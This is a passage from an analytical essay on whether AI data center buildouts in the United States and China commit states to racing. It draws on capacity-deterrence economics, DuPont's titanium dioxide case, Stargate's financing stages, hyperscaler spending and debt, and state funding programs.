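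Moving first also carries risks. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* studies firms with fixed costs they can avoid by leaving the market. In this setting, a newcomer can commit to so much capacity that the incumbent prefers to leave. To prevent this, the incumbent typically has to build less at the start. A head start might likewise make a state easier to push out if it has very large yearly bills for power and maintenance.

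### When building provokes building

In Dixit's example, every extra unit the incumbent produces makes the entrant want to produce half a unit less. Economists call choices strategic substitutes when, as here, one side's doing more makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements when it makes the other want to do more. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; published in a journal in 1985) showed that whether an aggressive move helps or hurts a firm strategically depends on whether it faces strategic substitutes or complements.

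Price competition between similar but not identical products is the standard case of complements. Holt and Scheffman describe a firm that invests to lower its running costs and then wants to charge less, so its competitor charges less too. Both firms sell more at lower prices, and the investor may be worse off than if it had not invested. In the output example, the same kind of investment made the competitor shrink. Bulow and colleagues conclude that firms facing complements will deliberately underinvest in fixed costs, whereas earlier studies had stressed excess capacity.

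In an AI race, one side's spending could lead its rival to spend either more or less. Suppose A and B compete for a prize that goes to whoever gets there first, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If the prize is worth *V* to B and A spends *x*, B does best by spending √(*Vx*) − *x*. The table gives this amount for *V* = 100 and *V* = 400.

| A spends | B's best reply if the prize is worth 100 to it | B's best reply if the prize is worth 400 to it |
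|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 51 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 49 | 21 | 91 |
| 64 | 16 | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

When A invests more, a rival that cares moderately about winning may spend less, while one that cares a great deal may spend more. Suppose A raises its spending from 49 to 64. If the prize is worth 100 to its rival B, B cuts its own spending from 21 to 16. If the prize is worth 400 to B, B raises its spending from 91 to 96.

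B's response also depends on whether A is behind or ahead. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to B. If A raises its spending from 9 to 25, B spends more, because A was far behind and has become a threat. B starts to cut back only once A has pulled ahead, and gives up only if A spends 100, the full value of the prize to B. If the prize is worth the same to A, A then gains nothing on balance.

This model leaves out the danger of a mutual race, which gives a player in a game of chicken a reason to yield. It also assumes that the chance of winning rises smoothly with spending. If a competitor needed some minimum scale to have any chance, B would drop out sooner. Still, the model shows that a state would need to know its rival's *V* before building to deter. When officials describe AI as decisive for national survival, they are describing a very high *V*, and if their rival sees it the same way, more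 building by one side is likely to lead the other to build more too.

Whether a race begins also depends on how easily each side can reverse its investment. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2008) models two firms that add and remove capacity in large blocks. In its examples, races to build are more likely when firms can recover part of their investment. The firms keep building at about the same size until one pulls ahead, and then both remove some of the excess capacity. Firms that can't remove capacity expect a race to leave a permanent glut, so they don't start one.

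Besanko and colleagues use this to explain why North American newsprint mills have raced to build and British brickmakers largely have not. The mills can convert their machines to make other kinds of paper, whereas brick kilns may collapse if they are shut down and relit. If states behave similarly, irreversible data centers would bind them more firmly but also make them more reluctant to start building. A rush to build could then be a sign that the builders expect to be able to get their money back.

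### What chemical companies did

*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987) examined 39 chemical product industries and found little evidence that incumbents had built excess capacity in advance to keep newcomers out. In industries with few firms, incumbents invested faster after a newcomer arrived, but they cut back to make room when another incumbent expanded.

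A rival that is already racing resembles an established competitor more than a newcomer, so that pattern gives some hope that it would make room for another state's expansion. But chemical companies make room because a glut hurts everyone's profits, and a state that fears for its security may not care about a glut. Evidence from other industries is also mixed. Robles cites three studies that found firms using idle capacity to prevent entry and two that did not.

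DuPont's expansion in titanium dioxide, a white pigment for paint, paper and plastics, looks much more like deliberate deterrence. In the early 1970s, high-grade ore became expensive and new pollution rules raised the costs of older plants. DuPont gained a cost advantage because it alone could use cheap low-grade ore in the newer, cleaner chloride process. In 1972 it decided to build enough capacity to supply nearly all the growth in American demand. It expected this to raise its market share from about 30 percent to 65 percent by 1985. The plan included a large new plant, which DuPont later located at De Lisle, Mississippi.

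In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged DuPont with attempting to monopolize the market. The case made many of DuPont's internal papers public, and the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) quotes them at length. They show that managers considered what competitors would see. Kerr-McGee, a smaller producer, had announced a plant of 50,000 tons a year but postponed it indefinitely in October 1975. The following year, DuPont's pigments department wrote that DuPont's "announced plans and visible actions at De Lisle" could influence Kerr-McGee's plans.

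The department had also estimated the value of keeping competitors small. *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, University of Ferrara lecture slides on a 1984 analysis by the economist Pankaj Ghemawat, reproduces the department's comparison from 1975. If DuPont only kept its share, it expected competitors to add 160,000 tons of capacity by 1981 and valued its own cash flow over the next decade at $14 million. If it built De Lisle for a start in late 1979, it expected competitors to add only 50,000 tons and valued that cash flow at $73 million.

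When an FTC judge issued his findings in 1979, none of DuPont's competitors had begun an expansion program since 1970, and DuPont's share had risen to 42 percent by 1977. But the competitors stopped expanding two years before DuPont adopted its strategy, so the strategy can't have been the only cause. Demand was also weak, with Americans using about as much titanium dioxide in 1977 as in 1972. DuPont's own analysts thought Kerr-McGee would make more money by selling its processed ore than by turning it into pigment. A competitor with higher costs in a stagnant market had good reason not to build, regardless of what DuPont did.

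The purpose of the expansion is also in dispute. The FTC dismissed the case in 1980, finding that DuPont's lower costs and demand forecasts justified the plan, and that blocking competitors may have been an effect but was not its primary purpose. Ghemawat tested this by calculating whether the expansion would have been profitable enough without the higher prices DuPont expected once competitors had held back. It would not have been if DuPont required a return of between 13.2 and 19.6 percent a year. The Ferrara slides describe a required return in that range as nearly certain. However, corporate bonds with DuPont's top credit rating yielded only 7.3 to 8.8 percent, so the conclusion holds only if DuPont required a much higher return from a risky plant than from a safe loan.

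By December 1977 demand had fallen short of the forecasts, and the pigments department had to consider delaying De Lisle. It advised against a delay because DuPont had already spent or committed $140 million of the $182 million authorized, which left at most $42 million to save. The department also calculated that the pigment business would break even in the plant's first year under pessimistic assumptions, and noted that DuPont could finish the plant and mothball it until demand recovered. A delay would have saved so little partly because DuPont had signed contracts that committed it to future spending. A data center owner with firm chip orders could be in the same position long before the site opens.

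### Persisting because the money is spent

DuPont's managers were comparing the cost of finishing the plant with the value of the finished plant, as a rational actor should. People may also persist because they hate to see money wasted or to admit a mistake, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. A government prone to it would stay committed even if its data centers had become worthless.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known field experiment on sunk costs. Some buyers of season tickets at a university theater, chosen at random, received a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same tickets. The difference largely disappeared in the second half. *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Friedman and colleagues, 2007) describes a computer game in which people paid to reach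 an island and then decided how long to dig there for treasure. The researchers varied the game in many ways to bring out the fallacy but found only a small and erratic effect.

The sunk cost fallacy probably exists, but it is too unreliable for a rival to count on. Neither experiment involved a government, where a new leader can cancel a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake. If the fallacy does operate, its effect should grow with the amount already lost, whereas the ordinary commitment from built capacity depends only on what the chips can still do.

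## How much of the American buildout is spent and cannot be undone

Capacity commits its owner only once it exists, and many of the sums reported for AI data centers are for capacity that doesn't exist yet. Backers first announce a project, then lenders and investors finance it, customers sign contracts to use it, builders put it up, and the owner switches it on. The order can vary, because lenders often want a customer's contract before they lend. Backers can drop a project at almost no cost when they have only announced it, but they usually lose more by leaving at each later stage.

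### Stargate, stage by stage

Stargate started with targets of $500 billion over four years and ten gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. Gigawatts measure how much electricity a site can draw, which roughly determines how much compute it can hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025), a one-gigawatt site's demand is comparable to that of nearly a million homes. The five new sites brought planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. OpenAI (2025) said at the time that it was on course to secure the full $500 billion and ten gigawatts by the end of 2025.

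In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed ten gigawatts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that this figure is a total of signed contracts, so a site due to open in 2028 counts as much as one already running. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* adds that OpenAI had signed three of the ten gigawatts in the previous 90 days. It therefore had only about seven at the end of January, meaning it beat the 2029 deadline but missed the earlier one it had set in September.

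The meaning of "Stargate" had also changed, from a venture among OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to what Bloomberg describes as a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. Two of the last three gigawatts came from Amazon, which was not a founder. A rival that checks the ten gigawatts against the plan of January 2025 is therefore comparing OpenAI's wider data center plans with those of the original venture.

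The loans are much smaller than the announcements. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists $7.1 billion in debt for the first Stargate site, $38 billion for two other Oracle projects and $18 billion for Oracle's campus in New Mexico. These total about $63 billion, an eighth of the announced $500 billion. The actual total is higher, because these figures leave out the bonds for Oracle's Michigan campus and whatever the companies have paid from their own funds.

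Oracle has a lease, a lender and a construction site for the New Mexico campus, but the campus's power supply is late. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов*, puts the cost of the campus at $165 billion, about nine times the loan. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Oracle will own the site's chips and OpenAI will use them. A state official has twice blocked the gas pipeline's route, and Oracle has delayed the pipeline, pushing the start into 2027.

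Oracle also sent the site's developer a notice of force majeure, a claim that events outside a company's control excuse or postpone its obligations. According to 董, people familiar with the loan say Oracle must pay the rent even if the campus never gets electricity. If they are right, the lease binds Oracle more firmly than the unfinished site does. Still, the notice shows that a company with a binding lease may look for a way out when a project runs late.

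OpenAI has left other projects while it was still cheap to do so. The Decoder reports that it paused a British project because of energy costs, dropped a site in Norway, and lost a planned expansion of its first site, in Abilene, Texas. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of a Data Center Knowledge article, attributes the Abilene cutback to financing trouble and new demand forecasts. Microsoft has since arranged to use additional buildings there. Construction on the main campus continues, and its first buildings are running.

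In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with plans for at least ten gigawatts of new power infrastructure. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the first 0.8 gigawatts of computing capacity should open in 2028 and that construction will last through 2032. A rival that assumed all ten gigawatts would be available in 2028 would overestimate the campus's capacity that year by a factor of about twelve.

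| Stage | Where Stargate stands | What the backers would lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $500 billion and 10 gigawatts | Some reputation |
| Financed | At least $63 billion in loans for four projects | Fees, and any money already spent |
| Contracted | More than 10 gigawatts by April 2026 | Rent or penalties, unless another tenant takes over |
| Under construction | New Mexico, Ohio, Michigan and the rest of Abilene | The cost of the work so far, minus what a buyer would pay |
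| Running | The first buildings at Abilene | Future earnings, minus what a buyer would pay |

### What the largest companies have spent and promised

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have already spent more than Stargate's founders promised. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that the four spent over $515 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, nearly three times the level of two years earlier according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

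These totals overstate American spending on AI. They cover the companies' operations worldwide, and about $28 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter went outside its cloud division. But the totals also leave out Oracle and many smaller builders.

The four companies used to pay for construction easily out of their earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. It fell to $62 billion in the following year, and in the third quarter of 2026 free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

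The four companies have promised far more than they have spent. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg analysis, puts their commitments and Oracle's at more than $3 trillion in total. About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. The companies count commitments differently, and some include payments unrelated to data centers, such as Alphabet's fees for content.

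These payments are installment costs only if the company can't escape them; otherwise they are closer to plans. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that lenders have been studying the conditions under which large technology customers could reduce or end their commitments. A rival government would also want to read the clauses that set those conditions, but most of them are private.

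Meta's lease on Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana, can run for 20 years, but the first term, which begins in 2029, is only four. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, sets out the terms. Bond investors provided about $27 billion for construction, while Meta reports an initial lease commitment of $12.3 billion. If Meta leaves before 20 years, it must compensate the bondholders for their losses. That penalty ties Meta's hands, because Meta pays it only if it leaves. But Meta could avoid the penalty by staying for 20 years, even if it trained no frontier models.

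### What an owner could get back

The assets differ in how long they last and how much an owner could recover. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity, of electricity or chips for example, even if it doesn't take delivery. The table's lifespans for buildings and chips are the ones Google uses in its accounts.

| Asset | Life | Salvage value | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
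| Land and buildings | 7 to 40 years for data centers | High for a finished hall with power while demand lasts, low for a half-built one | Sunk, apart from the resale price |
| Grid connections and turbines | Often decades | An owner can sell turbines or their electricity, but can't move a power line | Sunk for connections, partly recoverable for turbines |
| Chips | About 6 years | Easy to move and resell, but the price falls as better chips appear | Sunk, or reducible if they pay off only in a continued race |
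| Leases | 4 to 30 years | The tenant may be able to sublet | Installment, with tied hands if there is a penalty for leaving |
| Take-or-pay contracts | A few years to decades | The buyer may be able to resell what it has to buy | Installment |
| Debt | Often 5 years or more | None, though the borrower may refinance or default | Installment |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. If a company borrows $10 billion to build a data hall, the same $10 billion appears once as the hall and again as the debt.

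Demand from outside the race raises the salvage value of data center buildings. 董 describes a data center that a developer is building for Jane Street, a trading firm. The same article mentions that CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company, is now developing a data center for Meta. Microsoft's arrival at Abilene also shows that another company can use space that OpenAI doesn't want.

New restrictions on construction may raise the value of finished sites further. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reports a moratorium on new data center approvals in Texas, where companies already have $89.5 billion of data centers under construction. *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*, 赵's summary of a Financial Times article, cites a bond investor who thinks local opposition makes data centers already in operation more valuable. Owners of finished sites could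 therefore leave the business more easily.

A sale within the United States does not reverse the investment for the country, though. If OpenAI gives up a data hall and Microsoft moves in, the country has as much compute as before. National capacity falls only if someone switches the chips off, lets them wear out or sells them abroad. Domestic salvage value therefore weakens a company's promise but does not necessarily reduce the state's capacity.

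Deutscher reports that Nvidia has agreed to protect SB Energy, which owns a data center site in Ohio, against a low salvage value. Under the reported agreement, Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons its lease and nobody replaces it. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia will make up the shortfall, up to $105 billion. SB Energy can therefore build without carrying much of the risk that the race slows. The agreement shifts much of that risk to Nvidia's shareholders without reducing it, and gives Nvidia a strong reason to keep the site full of its chips.

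### A campus after three years

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $50 billion. The owner spends $30 billion on chips, which it writes off evenly over five years, and $20 billion on buildings and power, which it writes off evenly over 20. After three years, the chips are worth $12 billion on paper and the rest is worth $17 billion, for a total of $29 billion.

Published figures give a similar result. Stargate's targets of $500 billion and ten gigawatts also imply $50 billion per gigawatt, although the September 2025 plan implies more than $57 billion. Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was for servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent was for data centers. At that split, a $50 billion campus consists of $32.5 billion of equipment and $17.5 billion of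 buildings and power. The table still uses a 20-year life for the buildings, within Google's range of seven to 40 years.

| Years after opening | Equipment ($ billion) | Buildings and power ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.50 | 17.50 | 50.00 |
| 3 | 16.25 | 14.88 | 31.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

If the buildings last seven years instead, the total after three years falls to about $26 billion, and if they last 40 years, it rises to about $32 billion. The total is more sensitive to the life of the equipment. If that is three years, only the $15 billion of buildings and power is left. Google designs many of its own chips, so a company that buys from Nvidia may spend a larger share of its money on equipment.

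How long chips last is in dispute. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused cloud companies of inflating their profits by writing off equipment too slowly, even though Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. But Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said customers had fully booked its A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

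Both sides could be right, because a chip can become too slow for training the best models long before it stops earning money. Its owner may then use it for inference for years. Burry's short estimates of chip life may therefore be closer to how long a chip purchase commits its owner to racing, while the longer estimates in company accounts may better reflect how long the chip has commercial value.

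In either case the commitment weakens unless the owner renews it. To keep a campus at the frontier after six years, the owner in the table has to spend another $32.5 billion on new equipment, or about $5.4 billion a year if a sixth is replaced annually. At ten gigawatts, the yearly bill is $54 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects customers to buy these replacements, and said the data centers in the Ohio deal "can be upgraded repeatedly with each new generation."

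The old buildings make renewal more likely. Suppose six more years of racing are worth $40 billion to the owner, after running costs. The owner would not build a new campus for $50 billion, but would refit the existing one for $32.5 billion. If the value of racing fell to $25 billion, the owner would do neither. A government that wanted to slow down could wait until the value fell below the cost of refitting and let the chips age, which would be much easier than closing a new campus.

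### From training to inference

Owners can switch chips from training to inference before the chips age. Much of the demand for the new sites already comes from customers who want to use existing models. Amazon told investors that its capacity serves companies running both ordinary and AI workloads, and Meta said that its Muse models need a lot of compute to run. Fitzgerald also counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they report results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter.

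This flexibility protects lenders, because a campus can keep paying its debts after a halt to frontier training. For the same reason, the campus is a weaker signal of resolve to race.

The revenue an owner would lose by halting training depends on what its competitors do. If American companies stopped training and Chinese companies didn't, some customers would move to the newer Chinese models. Part of the American revenue would then depend on continuing to race, and the outlay would work like a reducible cost. If both countries stopped by agreement, customers would have no newer models to switch to, and American owners could keep most of their income. The buildout may therefore be a fairly strong commitment against slowing down alone but a much weaker one against slowing down jointly with China.

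### The fall in AI shares

Lenders became cautious before share prices collapsed. Worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). By mid-October, 赵 reports, CoreWeave's bonds were trading below 80 cents on the dollar, which many investors treat as a sign of distress. The bonds for Hyperion had fallen to about 92 cents and those for Oracle's Michigan campus to 87. OpenAI had just postponed its stock market listing until 2027, and its revenue had been well below expectations. Nvidia lost about $270 billion in market value in a week.

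On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion. Reuters links investors' anxiety partly to the American midterm elections, which they expected to bring more oversight of data centers. On 24 November CoreWeave's shares fell nearly 12 percent, and the yield on one of its bonds passed 17 percent, according to 金融界's *AI信贷担忧升温，CoreWeave股价跌近12%* (2026). The cost of insurance against an Oracle default rose to about 356 basis points, or roughly $356,000 a year for every $10 million of debt. Insuring the debt of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also became more expensive that day.

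Smaller builders were the first to have trouble raising money. Some banks told Reuters' sources that they were reluctant to finance more AI projects, even with guarantees from companies like Google and Anthropic. Nebius, which rents out AI computing capacity, dropped a planned bond sale and borrowed $3.5 billion against collateral instead. Firmus, another such company, shelved its stock market listing. CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds but had to offer a discount and pay 7.875 percent interest, even though its tenant was Meta. 董 reports that no major deal had yet collapsed, and that many companies cared more about opening quickly than about borrowing costs.

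The largest companies had not retreated when they reported results in late October. The low end of their combined spending plans for 2026 was $80 billion higher than in January, and several said they would spend even more in 2027. Microsoft did lower its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity. These statements came before the crash of 5 November, so they don't show how the companies responded to it. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle later said the money it raised in early November gave it all the funding it needed for its current round of investment, including the work for OpenAI.

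### Does building through losses show more resolve?

Construction during a boom is weak evidence of resolve, because a state without resolve would probably build too. A rival can infer more from construction during a slump, when there are fewer commercial reasons to build.

That reasoning applies much more to new projects than to unfinished ones. Like DuPont at De Lisle, an owner that has already spent most of the cost of a campus may do best to finish it after the market falls, even if it has no interest in the race. The same owner might refuse to start another. A rival should therefore learn little from continued construction on sites begun in 2025, and more from sites that companies begin after prices fall.

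Even a new site may reflect optimism about revenue rather than resolve to race. Gartner, a research company cited by 赵, calculates that operators of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to earn a reasonable return, and expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion. A company that built despite believing this would be making a large sacrifice. But Amazon told investors it believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, so if it is mistaken, its losses will be evidence of optimism.

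Companies with heavy debts have another reason to keep building. If stopping would bankrupt them, their shareholders have little more to lose by continuing, and lenders would bear most of any further loss. Some of the companies that build most aggressively in a slump may do so out of desperation, which a rival could mistake for resolve.

A cutback would be just as hard to interpret. If lenders stopped funding all builders, even those resolved to race would have to stop, so falling construction would be weak evidence that the United States was ready to slow down. It would be stronger evidence if the federal government could easily have paid for the sites and chose not to.

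## Whose resolve the money shows: companies, states and voters

A company that builds a data center campus shows what it expects to earn. It doesn't decide whether the United States slows down, because it can't stop its competitors from racing or sign an agreement with China. Only the president and Congress could hold back every American developer at once. A rival government therefore has to work out what private spending implies about the government that allows it.

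How strongly data center construction signals Washington's resolve to race depends on how likely an unresolved government would be to allow it. Suppose a rival gives even odds that Washington is resolved, and thinks a resolved Washington would certainly let the companies build. If the rival thinks an unresolved Washington would let them build nine times out of ten, seeing the construction raises its belief that Washington is resolved from 50 to only 53 percent. If it thinks an unresolved Washington would let them build only half the time, its belief rises to 67 percent.

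In January 2025 the first case was closer to the truth. Companies were paying for Stargate, and data centers weren't yet unpopular. As late as September 2025, a poll cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found Americans evenly split on them. Even a president with no interest in racing would have had little reason to turn down a free investment.

### What Washington has contributed

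Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, argues that the federal government is coordinating the AI market by reducing the risks of construction, opening foreign markets and taking stakes in important firms.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), he also told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for projects such as data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The same month, the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centers and power plants and said it would invite private partners. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that by October the department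 had asked for proposals for three of the sites.

At a fifth federal site, Portsmouth in Ohio, the Department of Energy is working with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on ten gigawatts of new power generation. The department's *Powering America’s AI Future* also describes a $26.5 billion loan package to Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which closed in February 2026 and will add more than 16 gigawatts to the grid. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* criticizes federal favors to the industry, including faster adoption of AI by government agencies and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for Microsoft's data centers.

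The Trump administration has also committed more than $10 billion for stakes in 11 companies that make chips, produce nuclear energy or mine rare earths, according to Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*. In August 2025 it exchanged $8.9 billion in promised grants for about a tenth of one of them, the chipmaker Intel. Tax relief may be worth even more. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026), which opposes the buildout, calculates that federal policy let three companies avoid $50 billion in taxes in 2025.

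| Contribution | What Washington would lose by withdrawing it |
|---|---|
| Permits and emergency orders | Almost nothing, since a later order can cancel them |
| Federal land | Rent, and any compensation it owes to tenants |
| Loans | Little, unless the borrowers default |
| Equity stakes | Part of their value, if a slowdown hurts the companies |
| Tax relief | Nothing; it would collect more tax |
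| Procurement | The cost of switching tools, but only if existing models became unavailable |

The loans are large but far from a sunk cost. Georgia Power and Alabama Power owe the money whether or not AI companies buy the electricity, which the utilities can sell to other customers. The government can also withdraw promised loans. The Compute Law Blog reports that after Congress changed the lending program, the department said it was restructuring, revising or eliminating 80 percent of the portfolio inherited from the Biden administration. The $29.9 billion in loans and conditional commitments it said it was canceling is more than the whole package for the two utilities.

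The equity stakes come closest to tying Washington's hands, because a slowdown that hurt chipmakers would also cost the Treasury money. But ten billion dollars is only about 0.15 percent of annual federal spending, and Washington could sell the shares before announcing a slowdown.

The federal government has also tried to keep its own costs down. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes the policy as a trade in which the largest cloud companies get faster permits and access to federal land but must pay for the power and grid connections they need. This makes federal support a weak signal of resolve, since a government with little resolve could afford it too. A rival should mainly conclude that American capacity will grow faster.

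A bailout would be more informative, depending on its terms. A government might rescue a bankrupt builder only to protect banks and pension funds, but if it paid for the next generation of training chips, the expense would be harder to explain by anything other than the race.

### China's chip fund and the 2026 plan

State money solves part of the attribution problem, because a government that pays for data centers can also decide to stop. China has two large programs of this kind.

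China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund invests in chipmakers and their suppliers. The government set up its third phase in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion, slightly more than the first two phases combined. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and the biggest state banks also contribute. Registered capital is the amount shareholders have committed to pay in, so it is a firmer figure than one in a press announcement, but it does not show how much the fund has spent.

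Beijing launched the first phase in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, so it wanted its own chip industry before anyone was racing to build frontier language models. It might well have continued the fund without an AI race, since chip plants also supply the rest of the electronics industry. The third phase is therefore good evidence that Beijing will pay for self-sufficiency in chips, but only indirect evidence of its resolve to race in frontier AI.

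The other program is a national network of AI data centers. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a June 2026 Bloomberg report that cites unnamed sources. They said the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. The network would join scattered computing sites into a single grid by 2028. The state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips.

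Officials have since confirmed the general direction. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the industry ministry announced coordinated monitoring of computing power across the country in September, as construction of a unified national network accelerated. It also describes gigawatt-scale parks that China Mobile is deploying. The budget, the 80 percent requirement and the 2028 deadline still come only from Bloomberg's sources, who were describing a draft. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, gives a figure of $560 billion, but for information infrastructure in general, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the $295 billion.

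If the reported Chinese state budget is right, it averages $59 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend about 12 times as much in 2026. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because the Chinese figure excludes separate investment by private companies such as Alibaba, while the American figure includes warehouses and foreign sites. Even so, state spending can be better evidence of a state's resolve than a larger sum spent by companies.

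Prior (2026), in *China Plans $300 Billion Data Center Blitz To Challenge U.S. Dominance*, writes that the plan relies heavily on government debt, including very long-term bonds. Beijing must pay the interest on those bonds whether or not it keeps racing, so this installment cost doesn't make racing more attractive relative to slowing down.

### Idle sites and second thoughts

Asia Times reports that during China's earlier data center boom, local governments and companies had launched more than 500 projects by 2024, many of them in western regions with cheap land and renewable power. By 2025, up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was reportedly idle. Builders had designed many western sites for training just as demand moved to inference, which works best close to users in the eastern cities. President Xi Jinping warned against overinvestment in AI, and the boom cooled. Prior adds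 that developers reportedly scrapped hundreds of projects.

China's cutbacks are evidence that Beijing can reverse course when investment looks wasteful, and it did so within about three years. A rival could still read the earlier spending as a sign of resolve, since China kept paying for capacity that earned little, but chips left idle do not train models.

The plan of 2026 may be more informative about resolve than the boom of 2022 to 2024. Officials who approve a new network after seeing the old one stand empty know how large the losses could be, so they are less likely to be building out of optimism. But demand has recovered. China Money Network reports that customers have booked the entire first phase of the Galaxy Campus, a very large site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. If officials now expect such sites to fill, the new plan is again partly a commercial bet.

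One industrial zone in Ulanqab has signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan, according to *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026). The zone has built 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000 are in operation. The other 36 percent are not in use, though some of them may be new racks whose chips haven't arrived.

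Much of this enthusiasm is local. In the South China Morning Post article *Backlash vs boom*, Chen (2026) describes towns and counties competing for data centers. Officials announced a 100 billion yuan computing park, due to open by 2030, on a barren island off the small coastal town of Shatian. A town's plans are better evidence of its officials' hopes for growth than of Xi's willingness to race, so it is also hard to tell whose resolve Chinese public spending shows.

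Beijing has reduced that problem by taking more control. China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026) reports that large projects now need national approval before construction, a rule meant to curb speculative building. Approved projects are better evidence of what the central government wants than those counties started on their own.

### What a state is paying for

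Even when the national government clearly pays, it may have motives other than racing at the frontier. It may want insurance in case another country cuts off its supply of chips or computing services, jobs and investment in poorer regions, or the prestige of owning very large computers. A state with that insurance could race or slow down, and a state that builds for jobs or prestige might accept a slowdown in AI development as long as construction continued.

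| Motive | What the state would build | If foreign chips were freely available | If a site lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | A few very large training sites for its best developers | Buy as many as it could | Keep it if it helped train better models |
| Insurance | Chip plants, and sites that run on domestic chips | Still favor domestic chips | Keep it if it gave domestic chipmakers orders |
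| Regional policy | Many sites across poorer areas | Buy whatever was cheapest | Keep it while it brought jobs |
| Prestige | A few record-breaking sites | Buy the most famous | Keep it open, though perhaps half empty |

China has already faced a partial version of the test in the third column. The Trump administration had loosened some restrictions on chip exports by 2025. Yet Prior reports that Beijing required data centers to buy at least half of their chips locally from August 2025, and had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects by November. Projects less than 30 percent finished reportedly had to remove the foreign chips they had installed. Chinese chips were slower and used more energy, so China was giving up compute in the short run. A state that only wanted to reach the frontier quickly would not have made that choice, which suggests that the motive was insurance.

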